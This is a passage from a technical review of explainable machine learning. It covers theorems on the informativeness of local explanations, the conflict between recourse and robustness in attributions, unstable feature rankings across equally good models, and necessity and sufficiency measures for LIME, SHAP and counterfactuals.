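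The lender can limit its promise to inputs near the borrower's. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within that radius. For example, the lender could promise that for any income within $5,000 of the borrower's, each extra $1,000 lowers the risk by 0.015 to 0.025 if nothing else changes. With such guarantees, gradients are informative even if the only other thing the recipient knows about the model is a limit on its slope.

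Stated limits on a model also make its explanations easier to challenge. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a rule that outputs 1 when a person either is of a particular gender or has an income above 50,000, but not both. Someone of one gender could then get a different decision by earning more, and someone of the other by earning less. In a linear model, extra income pushes everyone's score in the same direction, so a lender that claimed to use one would contradict itself by giving both explanations.

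### Real models are always limited

One objection is that no real model is arbitrarily complicated. A tree stored on a computer has finite depth, and a network has a finite number of weights. For a narrow enough class of models, the theorems themselves imply that explanations are informative.

But the definition requires only that the explanation rule out something with a probability above zero, which may be very little. The proof for counterfactuals on trees of known depth uses a sample that fills every region the tree can have. The counterfactual requires one more region, so no tree that agrees with it can fit the whole sample. For a depth of 20, the sample must contain at least 1,048,575 inputs in a special arrangement. The counterfactual is informative under the definition, but a borrower learns almost nothing from it about how the model treats other applicants.

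The framework doesn't measure how much an explanation rules out, which is what matters in practice. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open how simple a class must be for its explanations to be useful. The class need not be very simple, because image classifiers with low curvature can still be accurate.

### Probable conclusions

The definition of informativeness also excludes conclusions that are probable but not certain. If an anchor has 95% precision, a random applicant covered by the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same decision as the borrower. Most people would call that informative, but under the theorem such an anchor is uninformative on deep trees because any particular sample might consist entirely of exceptions.

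SHAP on deep trees raises the same problem. If a model predicts a risk of 0.94 and the SHAP scores add up to 0.70, the model's average output is 0.24. For any one model with this average and outputs between 0 and 1, the mean output for 1,000 random applicants will be within 0.05 of 0.24 with a probability of more than 98%. This bound assumes that the model is fixed before the applicants are drawn, but in the theorem the sample is fixed first and the tree is then chosen to fit it.

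With a prior over models, meaning a judgement of how probable each one is, an explanation can be useful even when it doesn't rule out any answer. Suppose a borrower thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is linear and a 10% chance that it has small wiggles that make its gradient unrelated to the overall trend. If upward and downward trends are equally likely, a gradient showing that income lowers risk raises the probability of a downward trend from 50% to 95%. Gradients still don't meet the definition of informative for this class of models, because any gradient is compatible with either trend.

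The 95% comes almost entirely from the prior assumption that 90% of such models are linear, which a borrower has little basis for making. A lender that wanted to hide something could also choose a model that the prior treats as improbable. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments of this kind to future work, so their theorems do not rule out that explanations are good evidence about typical trained models.

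In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use probabilities to measure how much an explanation could improve the average result of a specified decision, such as whether to perform a biopsy. In their example with hospital records and chest X-rays, a similar past case carried more information about the patient's condition than LIME or SHAP scores did, but all of these explanations carried much less than the patient's full data. Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the features and the prediction, and knows how they relate to the outcome, gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. People may still benefit, because they can't extract all the information in the data.

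### Informative and useful

Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. It is not sufficient because a person may be unable to use the information or may not need it. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions.

Whether an explanation needs to meet this definition depends on its use. A borrower who learns that an income of 45,000 dollars would lead to approval, with everything else unchanged, can aim for exactly that income. This counterfactual is useful even if it reveals nothing about an income of 45,100 dollars. The definition doesn't capture that usefulness because it tests random inputs, and with continuous features a random input almost never matches the one in the explanation.

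The 2025 version of the paper began from an informal conjecture that if a model has useful local explanations for all inputs, it must already be simple. The theorems support this for gradients, SHAP scores, imperfect anchors and ordinary counterfactuals, if "useful" means informative and "simple" means that the recipient knows of a suitable limit. But perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals are informative for trees of any depth. To give one, the provider has to guarantee the model's decision throughout a region, which is hard for a complicated model, and the region may be too small to matter.

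## Why attributions that guide action cannot also be robust

The closest counterfactual shows a refused applicant exactly what to change, but two nearly identical applicants can receive opposite instructions. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022; *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) prove that such conflicts are unavoidable for some models. If a method always points people towards a better outcome when one is within reach, its explanations for these models must change abruptly somewhere. The theorem does not assume completeness or linearity, so it also covers gradients and counterfactual explanations, which the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not.

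### Two requirements

Fokkema and colleagues treat an attribution as a direction of change. For example, scores of (2, −1) mean that the person should raise the first feature by 2 units for every unit they lower the second.

A person with features x can change them by at most a distance δ, perhaps with further limits, such as being unable to change their age. Let T(x) be the set of inputs within reach that give the person what they want. That might be approval, f(y) ≥ 0, or a credit score at least τ points higher, f(y) − f(x) ≥ τ. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

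φ(x) = α · (y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0

This is a weak requirement, because the attribution can have any length and can point to any of the available options. If T(x) is empty, the attribution can be anything.

That exemption covers a lot of people. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes replacing standard attributions with scores designed for recourse. It reports that in a credit dataset of 1,000 people, 7% to 29% of those refused, depending on the model, could not get approval through any change open to them. A recourse-sensitive method could still give these people a list of scores, which they might mistake for advice.

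Robustness here means that φ is continuous, so the scores change as little as one likes if the change in x is small enough. Many researchers require Lipschitz continuity, which also limits how fast the scores change. The theorem also applies to their definition, because every Lipschitz continuous method is continuous.

### The conflict in one dimension

One example in the paper is an automatic check of profile photos. Let x measure how much brighter the background is than the person. Suppose the check accepts photos with enough contrast (|x| ≥ 1) and applicants can change x by at most 1.2.

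| Rejected photos | Can reach −1 | Can reach 1 | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below −0.2 | Yes | No | Negative |
| x from −0.2 to 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Positive or negative |
| x above 0.2 | No | Yes | Positive |

A continuous function that is negative below −0.2 and positive above 0.2 must be zero somewhere in between. An attribution of zero gives the person at that point no direction in which to change their photo, even though a change in either direction could get it accepted. So no attribution can be both continuous and recourse sensitive for this check.

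For this model, the conflict arises only when δ, the distance people can move, is at least 1 but less than 2. If δ is below 1, applicants near the middle cannot reach either boundary, so the attribution may pass through zero there. If δ is at least 2, everyone can reach both boundaries, and the method's recommendation for all rejected applicants can be to lighten the background.

### The general theorem

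For any δ > 0, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. This holds if the person's goal depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, the goal is neither impossible nor already met for every output, and the feature space contains a line segment longer than δ along which people can move. It holds whether people face no other limits on what they can change, can change only a few features, or can move only in certain directions.

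The proof builds a model much like the photo check. Its output is unsatisfactory in the middle of the segment and satisfactory towards both ends. If there are several features, the model depends on only one. That feature's score must then pass through zero, as before.

With two features, an attribution can turn gradually from left to right without shrinking to zero, but in the model from the proof it would at some point have to point purely along the irrelevant feature, which doesn't help. Turning also fails for a model that rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1, if δ is at least 1 but below 2. People near the edge cannot move far enough to cross the whole circle, so their attributions never point straight back through the centre. The Poincaré–Bohl theorem, which generalises the one-dimensional argument, then implies that a continuous attribution is zero somewhere inside the circle.

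The conflict arises even for a model as simple as f(x) = x², if a person wants to raise the output by τ and δ is at least √τ. It can also arise when a model doesn't favour both extremes of a feature. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income score or collateral score is at least 1, and applicants can raise only one of these, by at most 0.5. An applicant at (0.9, 0.1) has to raise income, and one at (0.1, 0.9) has to raise collateral. A chain of applicants through (0.9, 0.9) connects the two, and everyone along it has at least one option. A valid attribution for each of them gives exactly one feature a non-zero score, so it must jump from income to collateral somewhere along the chain.

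### How the familiar methods fail

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must sometimes fail to provide recourse. For f(x) = x², its score is 2x for any noise width. At x = 0 the score is zero, although moving in either direction would raise the output.

Integrated Gradients is also continuous. Fokkema and colleagues test it on f(x) = exp(−x²), with a baseline of 0 and a person who wants to lower the output. The score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. For large positive x, the score points left, towards the peak of the curve, but the person should move right.

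As with the linear model discussed earlier, part of this failure comes from using the raw score without accounting for which side of the baseline the input is on. Dividing the score by x gives an average slope, and moving against that slope lowers the output from every starting point except x = 0.

For LIME and SHAP, Fokkema and colleagues used two rejected profile photos instead of a formula. The model's output was the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and darkening the background would have been enough to get either photo accepted. On one photo, the gradient methods and LIME with automatically chosen image patches pointed in a useful direction, but SHAP and LIME with just two patches, person and background, did not. On the other photo, every method failed. LIME with two patches gave all pixels the same large positive score, SHAP gave them all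 the same tiny negative one, and the rest gave zero. Uniform scores don't help because brightening or darkening a whole photo evenly leaves its contrast unchanged. The gradient of the model's output is zero only when person and background are equally bright, so this photo corresponds to x = 0 in the example above.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation also defines an attribution, which is the difference between the suggested input and the current one. The nearest counterfactual is always recourse sensitive, because if any option is within reach, the nearest one is. The theorem therefore implies that this attribution is discontinuous for some models. In the photo example, an applicant at −0.01 should darken the background by 0.99, while one at 0.01 should lighten it by 0.99.

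For an approval decision without further constraints, the points with more than one nearest counterfactual have zero volume. Fokkema and colleagues argue that they still matter, because everyone near such a point has a neighbour who gets very different advice. If rejected photos were spread evenly between −1 and 1, 10% of applicants would be within 0.1 of someone who got the opposite instruction. A complicated model could have switching points near every applicant.

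### When both properties can hold

Both properties hold if people want approval and face no other constraints, and the model is continuous with a convex accepted region. The region is convex if any mixture of two accepted applications is also accepted. Under these conditions, every applicant has a single nearest counterfactual, which changes continuously with the input. Linear models have a convex accepted region, but the photo check does not, because it accepts −1 and 1 and rejects their midpoint, 0.

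Convexity is sufficient to avoid the conflict but not necessary, since the photo check causes no conflict when δ is 0.8. For a continuous model with one feature, Fokkema and colleagues show that the conflict is avoidable exactly when every rejected person who has a workable direction can be assigned one so that the "left" and "right" groups do not touch. With δ = 0.8, a gap from −0.2 to 0.2 separates the groups. A similar condition covers several features when people can change only one. That case is common. In the credit dataset above, 48% to 74% of refused applicants could get approval by changing a single feature.

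Another way to avoid this conflict is to explain the decision in terms of more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected photo, and it doesn't change at x = 0. This works because people know how to increase contrast. "Improve your creditworthiness" would be just as stable, but most borrowers could not act on it.

### Returning several options

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of directions. The photo check could then give both directions to everyone between −0.2 and 0.2, so the advice would never flip to the opposite direction. The set still changes abruptly at −0.2 and 0.2, where one option appears or disappears.

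Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, work out what such a set can guarantee. Their method lists every counterfactual that is at most ε further away than the nearest one. The list as a whole is not robust, because an arbitrarily small step can remove options at the edge of the limit. But one person's nearest counterfactual stays on the list of anyone in the same class who is less than ε/2 away. Moving a distance s puts the old nearest option at most s further away and brings any other option at most s closer. The old option is therefore at most 2s further away than the new nearest one, which is less than ε when s is less than ε/2.

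With ε = 0.4, applicants whose photos fall between −0.2 and 0.2 see options at both ends. An applicant at 0.21 no longer sees the darker background, but it is 1.21 away and so out of reach anyway.

The full list is infinite for continuous features, so Leofante and Potyka select a few examples from the training data that lie in different directions, then move each one as close to the applicant as possible. They compared this with DiCE, a standard method for generating varied counterfactuals, on small neural networks and five datasets. When they slightly altered the input, their lists changed less than DiCE's but still changed. On a dataset of news articles, the average distance between the lists before and after the alteration was 0.88, compared with 1.73 for DiCE.

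### Other kinds of robustness

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of robustness. Advice may need to hold when the input changes, when the model is retrained, across several equally accurate models, or when a person follows it imprecisely. Only five of the 35 methods surveyed address changes in the input, the kind of robustness the theorem concerns. A counterfactual called "robust" in this literature can therefore still give similar applicants very different advice.

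Sometimes two kinds of robustness are compatible. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the nearest change that would secure approval from every linear model in an approximation of the Rashomon set, the models that fit the data about equally well. The change must satisfy

θ̂ · x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

where θ̂ contains the trained model's weights, H describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change, ε is the permitted loss of fit and t is the score needed for approval. The left side is the lowest score that any of these models gives. Each model accepts a convex region, so the region that all of them accept is convex too. The suggested input therefore never moves further than the applicant's own input does. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues apply the method to the last layer only, and the accepted region need not be convex in the original features.

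Other kinds of robustness can rule out recourse entirely. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) covers cases where people can influence some features only indirectly. Suppose a model uses income, an applicant can change only their education, and it is uncertain whether education affects income. If education has no effect on income in one plausible causal graph, no action is guaranteed to work in every plausible graph, even if more education would work in another. Unlike the theorem of Fokkema and colleagues, this result doesn't involve continuity.

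### Whether robustness is worth having

In the photo example, the best advice switches at x = 0, so an explanation that hides the switch is less accurate. Continuity would not help applicants on either side much. The attribution φ(x) = x is continuous and fails only at exactly 0, but it still gives applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 opposite advice, and their attribution scores count as similar only because both are tiny.

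A stricter form of robustness makes the scores wrong for more photos. Suppose the score has to be a step large enough to get the photo accepted, and can change by at most 9 units per unit of x. Around the switch, it has to go from about −1 to about 1, so the scores must be wrong on an interval at least 0.2 wide, a tenth of the range of rejected photos. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse should come first when the purpose is to help people change a decision, though they still want to avoid unnecessary jumps.

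Giving up robustness also has drawbacks. People expect similar applicants to get similar explanations, and may distrust a system that gives inconsistent ones. Abrupt changes in explanations can also hide discrimination. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, a 2021 paper, trained models that looked fair to auditors but, after a slight change to the input, let certain groups reverse a decision with changes up to 20 times smaller.

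The theorem does not imply such a gap in the size of the required change. Leofante and Potyka show that the distance to the nearest counterfactual cannot change by more than the input does. The applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 get opposite advice, but each needs a change of exactly 0.99. This guarantee holds only if the method finds the true nearest counterfactual, and it applies only to the distance that the method uses, which may not reflect the real effort involved. An auditor could therefore learn more by comparing the size of the advised change across slightly altered applications than by checking whether the advice stays the same.

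## Why one ranking cannot fit all equally good models

A lender that retrains its model on the same data may get a second model that predicts just as well but has a different feature ranking. Caraker and colleagues prove that no single ranking can then match both models. Their theorem covers the whole Rashomon set of equally good models, whereas the theorems in earlier sections concern explanations of one model at a time.

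### Three requirements and a short proof

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and the true outcome is 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂. The models 2·x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2·x₂ both predict the outcome almost perfectly, each with a mean squared error of 0.01 against an outcome variance of 8.91. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), SHAP gives the two features scores of (2, 1) in the first model and (1, 2) in the second.

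Caraker and colleagues ask three things of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it agrees with the scores of each model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is a full ranking if it orders every pair of features without ties. They call this "complete", but it is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which concerns the sum of the scores.

The proof uses two equally good models in which features j and k have opposite orders of importance. A stable ranking would be the same for both models, so it would be unfaithful to at least one of them.

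This argument doesn't use the third requirement, that the ranking be full. Caraker and colleagues define a faithful ranking as one that places j above k whenever the model gives j the higher score, so tying them in that case is unfaithful. Their summary, "pick two", doesn't follow from this definition, because faithfulness and stability remain incompatible even without a full ranking. They become compatible if a faithful ranking only has to avoid reversing a model's order. A ranking that ties x₁ and x₂ is then faithful and stable, but not full.

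### When good models must disagree

The theorem depends on the premise that two models exist with opposite feature rankings. This premise does not require the models to be accurate, so even useless models could satisfy it. Applying the theorem to equally good models requires a separate argument that both fit the data.

Symmetry between two features can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. If swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, then swapping these inputs in any model that gives them different average importance produces a new model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. This holds for any class of models that allows the swap, including neural networks and tree ensembles, but not for models designed to favor one feature.

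The symmetry argument does not use correlation, so it also applies to independent features. Correlation matters when the features are not symmetric. If the true outcome is 2·x₁ + x₂, the best linear model that gives both features equal weight is 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂, and its mean squared error is (1 − ρ)/2. For independent features this is 0.5, or 10% of the outcome's variance. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.05, or 0.6%. Anyone who tolerates slightly more error than the equal-weight model's must also accept models that rank x₂ first. Real features are rarely exactly symmetric, so the size of this error usually determines whether good models disagree about the ranking.

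Experiments by Caraker and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained 50 boosted tree models on a breast cancer dataset and measured how often two features changed order. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 did so 48% of the time, close to chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so 2% of the time. The researchers found no unstable pairs in a dataset of 32,581 loans, apparently the same public data that Pratama and Tseng used. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 in that dataset, but age contributed three times as much.

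It is less clear how different two features must be for their ranking to be stable. With a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.5, the flip rate is 40% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

These results concern average importance over a dataset, and the ranking for one person can behave differently. At (1, 0.4), the models 2·x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2·x₂ have scores of (2, 0.4) and (1, 0.8), so both rank x₁ first. Caraker and colleagues argue that individual rankings are on average at least as unstable as overall ones, but they assume that averaging over people does not change the gap between two features. If x₁ dominates for half the population and x₂ for the other half, the overall gap can vanish while every individual ranking stays the same across models.

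### How much training exaggerates the difference

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that rankings are unstable because whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to use keeps an advantage in later trees. They tested this on five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. The leading feature's share of the importance grew as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the scores.

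*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this mechanism into a formula. Once the model has used x₁, only the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict is new, and that part has a variance of 1 − ρ². Caraker and colleagues therefore assume that among T trees, the leading feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of its correlated partners gets (1 − ρ²)·T/(2 − ρ²). They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The leading feature is then overweighted by a factor of

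1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8. The table compares the formula with the ratios of split counts they measured:

| Levels of splits per tree | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

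The formula is too low at weak correlations and far too high at strong ones, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A corrected version, 1/(1 − αρ²) with α fitted at about 0.6, is more accurate for trees with a single split. At a correlation of 0.8, it gives 1.6, while the original formula gives 2.8.

Caraker and colleagues say the ratio is infinite for any positive correlation under Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights. They assume that Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and sets the other weights to zero. Lasso often does this when features are nearly identical, but not in general. For example, if two symmetric features have a correlation of 0.5, the exact solution with unlimited data gives them equal weights.

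A random forest trains each tree independently, so a feature favored in one tree has no advantage in the next. The ratio of two symmetric features' attributions is about 1 + O(1/√T), which approaches 1 as the number of trees T grows. The difference between the two features is therefore small, but their order can still flip from one forest to another.

### The survey of 77 datasets

To measure how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 boosted tree models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about their order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%)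 were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others.

A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has at least one unstable pair of features, even if both are near the bottom of the ranking. The 68% is therefore not the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction presents it that way.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because a test with 20 models would miss many pairs whose true rate is close to 10%. But testing many pairs also produces false alarms. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. With 20 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one crosses it is 79%. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

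### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The central theorem needs no added axioms because it assumes the two conflicting models as its hypothesis. The formula for boosted trees, 1/(1 − ρ²), needs axioms that specify the split counts and make a feature's importance proportional to its split count. Lean checks that the formula follows from these axioms, but not that real models satisfy them. In their experiments, importance per split varied between features by about 35% of its average for trees with one split and 66% for trees with six levels.

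The May paper lists 305 checked theorems and 16 axioms. In a later version of the code, Caraker and colleagues report 357 theorems and 6 axioms. They still have no formal proof of the random forest rate. The claim that ordinary training produces both orders also depends on an informal argument that training almost never gives two features exactly equal scores. Lean exposed two contradictions in the original axioms that informal review had missed.

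### Averaging or abstaining

One response is to average the scores of many independently trained models and report ties where the remaining differences are too small to trust. In simulations, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. But the two measures of tumour size still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but only 50 models were available, so every average probably used the same ones. Reaching a 5% flip rate would take about 120 models, according to the paper's formula.

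Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, had already proposed a more cautious response, which is to report only what all good models agree on. The user sets a maximum error ε, and the method places feature j above feature i only if

|φᵢ(h)| ≤ |φⱼ(h)| for every model h with an error of at most ε

It leaves out features whose scores are positive in some of these models and negative in others. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no order.

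In a test with five neural networks, the true function depended on x₁ and x₂ in the same way. Feature x₂ ranked first in four of the networks and in the average. In the fifth, which had the second-lowest error of the five, x₁ ranked first. The partial order placed both features above x₃ but left them unranked relative to each other.

Requiring every model to agree may seem too strict, since one dissenting model in a thousand is enough to remove a comparison, but it prevents the cycles that majority votes can produce. For example, if three models rank three features in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, two of the three place a above b, two place b above c, and two place c above a. Laberge and colleagues also prove that their unanimous comparisons never contradict the order from averaging scores or ranks, provided that all the averaged models are within the error limit.

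The main difficulty is choosing the limit ε. For the outcome 2·x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the partial order ranks x₁ first for any limit below 0.05 and leaves the two features unordered above it. Laberge and colleagues know of no clear rule for setting the limit. They can compute the order efficiently for additive models, kernel regression and random forests, but not for neural networks, whose Rashomon sets may be too large to estimate.

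### The model that made the decision

An applicant who was refused a loan could object that only one model made the decision, so the explanation should be faithful to that model and need not agree with models the lender never used. Caraker and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that the theorem describes the Rashomon set rather than a single deployed model, and that a fixed training procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. The conflict arises when someone retrains, audits or compares models.

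The objection holds when the goal is to explain one past decision. Averaging scores across equally good models could make that explanation false. Suppose the lender's model is 3·x₁ and an equally good alternative is 3·x₂. At (1, 1), the average scores are (1.5, 1.5), so x₂ gets a positive score even though the lender's model doesn't use it. A refusal notice based on these scores could wrongly list x₂ as a reason for the decision.

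The objection also weakens what Caraker and colleagues say about fairness audits. They call the result of a SHAP-based audit a coin flip if a stand-in for a protected attribute, such as postcode, is correlated with an equally important feature. But two retrained models may differ in how much they use postcode, and an auditor who examines the deployed model can learn about that model even if others use postcode differently.

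Agreement among other models can't establish how a particular model produced its scores either. Laberge and colleagues fitted their own models to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with a 54-year-old white defendant who had a lower score despite a longer record. In all models within 2% of the lowest loss, age accounted for the largest share of the difference, but race raised the score in some and lowered it in others. This shows that the difference can be explained without race. As Laberge and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish how COMPAS produced the scores, since their models used 7 features and COMPAS uses 137.

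The theorem matters for conclusions that go beyond one model. A researcher who wants to know which feature best predicts loan default can't rely on one model's ranking if equally good models reverse it. A borrower who spends a year improving the top-ranked feature may find that the lender's retrained model gives that feature less weight.

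## Necessity and sufficiency as a common measure for attributions and counterfactuals

Two models can use a feature in opposite ways and still get the same attributions. Suppose one lender approves an applicant only if both of two features equal 1 (the AND rule), and another approves if at least one does (the OR rule). For an applicant at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), SHAP gives (½, ½) under both rules. Under the AND rule, each feature is necessary but not sufficient for approval, because changing either to 0 leads to a refusal. Under the OR rule, each feature is sufficient but not necessary.

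With two features, a SHAP score is the average of a feature's pure effect and its full effect. The pure effect is the gain from adding the feature when the other is missing, and it measures sufficiency. The full effect is the loss when only that feature is removed, and it measures necessity. The pure and full effects are 0 and 1 under the AND rule, and 1 and 0 under the OR rule, so the SHAP score is ½ in both cases. An applicant therefore can't learn from the score whether they would still get the loan after losing one qualification.

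A counterfactual explanation would distinguish an AND rule from an OR rule. If an approved application meets both conditions, the nearest refused application differs from it in one feature under the AND rule and in two under the OR rule. Several researchers have therefore used necessity and sufficiency to compare attributions and counterfactuals on the same scale.

### Logical, probabilistic and causal definitions

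*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of definition of the two terms. In logic, a condition x is sufficient for an outcome y if x implies y, and necessary if y implies x, meaning that y never occurs without x. These definitions allow no exceptions, so few conditions in a real model meet them.

Probabilities allow for degrees of sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency becomes P(y | x), the share of cases meeting condition x that have outcome y. Necessity can become either P(x | y) or P(not y | not x). If one of these two measures of necessity equals 1, so does the other, but otherwise they can differ.

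The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal definitions concern what would have happened in the same cases under different conditions. Necessity is the probability that y would not have occurred without x, among cases that have both. For example, if Alice took an aspirin and has no headache, the necessity of the aspirin is the probability that she would have a headache without it. Sufficiency is the probability that x would have produced y, among cases that have neither.

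The table gives these measures for x₁ = 1 when all four combinations of the two features are equally likely.

| Measure | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, P(approved given x₁ = 1) | ½ | 1 |
| Necessity, P(x₁ = 1 given approved) | 1 | ⅔ |
| Necessity, P(refused given x₁ = 0) | 1 | ½ |
| Pearl's sufficiency | ½ | 1 |
| Pearl's necessity | 1 | ½ |

Every measure separates the two rules, although the two probabilistic versions of necessity disagree about the OR rule.

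### Estimating both from counterfactuals

Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, start from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causes. A feature value is an actual cause of a prediction if, for some setting of the other features, changing it would change the prediction. It is a but-for cause if changing it alone would change the prediction. Their example is a model of three features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ is at least 0.5. At (1, 1, 1), all three features are actual causes, but only x₁ is a but-for cause, because the sum still reaches 0.5 if only x₂ or only x₃ is set to 0.

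Conditions of this kind rarely hold for all settings of the other features, so Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues measure how often they hold. For a feature j with value a and a prediction y\*, and counting only but-for causes, the two measures are

α = P(changing xⱼ changes the output, given that xⱼ = a and the output is y\*)

β = P(the output is y\*, given that we set xⱼ to a)

Here α measures necessity and β measures sufficiency. If all eight inputs in the example are equally likely, x₁ has an α of 1 and a β of ¾, while x₂ has ½ for both.

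Calculating α and β exactly takes too many runs of a realistic model. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues instead use programs that search for counterfactuals. For each of N cases, the program looks for n different inputs that reverse the prediction. The estimates are

necessity = (number found by changing only xⱼ) / (n·N)

sufficiency = (number found by changing any features − number found with xⱼ fixed) / (n·N)

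These estimates can be far from α and β. Suppose an applicant's income secures approval for 99% of the possible values of the other features. Then β is 0.99, but a good search will find n counterfactuals among the remaining 1%, and the estimated sufficiency will be 0. For a feature with two possible values, the estimated necessity cannot exceed ⅛ when n is 8, because at most one counterfactual changes that feature alone.

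### How the top features of LIME and SHAP performed

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues tested the three features that LIME and SHAP each ranked highest, using 200 cases from each of three datasets. Adult-Income has eight features for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, LendingClub has eight for predicting whether a borrower repays, and German Credit has twenty. The researchers searched for up to eight counterfactuals per case with DiCE and with an older method by Wachter and colleagues.

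On German Credit, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed the prediction almost every time. This comparison favours the lower-ranked features, because it changes seventeen of them together but only one top feature. Within the top three, higher-ranked features were usually more necessary, so the rankings contained some information about necessity.

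Sufficiency was close to 0 on Adult-Income and German Credit. With any one of the top features fixed, the search still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals, so no single feature guaranteed the prediction. As explained above, this does not show that β was low.

LendingClub was different because one feature, the loan grade that the company assigns, dominated the predictions. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. Even so, the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20% with DiCE.

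In a larger test, the model predicted hospital admission from 222 features of emergency patients. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, this third feature was the severity level a nurse assigned on arrival. LIME therefore ranked a feature that could easily reverse the prediction below two that usually could not.

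Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also derive attributions from counterfactuals, scoring each feature by the share of counterfactuals in which its value changes. On German Credit, the two features that DiCE ranked highest in 98% of cases were 13th and 18th in LIME's average ranking. But a feature can change often even when changing it isn't necessary. For a model that outputs 1 if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, DiCE's counterfactuals at (1, 1) give x₁ a score of 0.975 and x₂ a score of 0.967. The scores are nearly equal because the search usually changed both features, although a large enough change to either one alone would have been sufficient.

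Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals focus on necessity, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency. This is only partly right for SHAP, because its scores also include full effects. Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria* that SHAP gives most weight to inputs with very few features replaced, which are informative about necessity, and to inputs with nearly all features replaced, which are informative about sufficiency.

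### Searching for minimal sufficient factors

Watson and colleagues measure sets of features instead of single ones, so they can detect that two features work only together. Their framework has four components:

- a model f with two possible outputs, such as approval and refusal
- a context, which is a probability distribution over the inputs to consider
- a list of factors, which are conditions that an input may or may not meet, such as keeping the applicant's original income and savings
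- an order of preference among factors, such as fewer features before more, or cheap changes before expensive ones

For a factor c and an outcome y, they define

sufficiency = P(f(z) = y, given that z meets c)

necessity = P(z meets c, given that f(z) = y)

where z is a random input from the context. A factor is minimal if its sufficiency reaches a threshold τ and no preferred factor reaches it.

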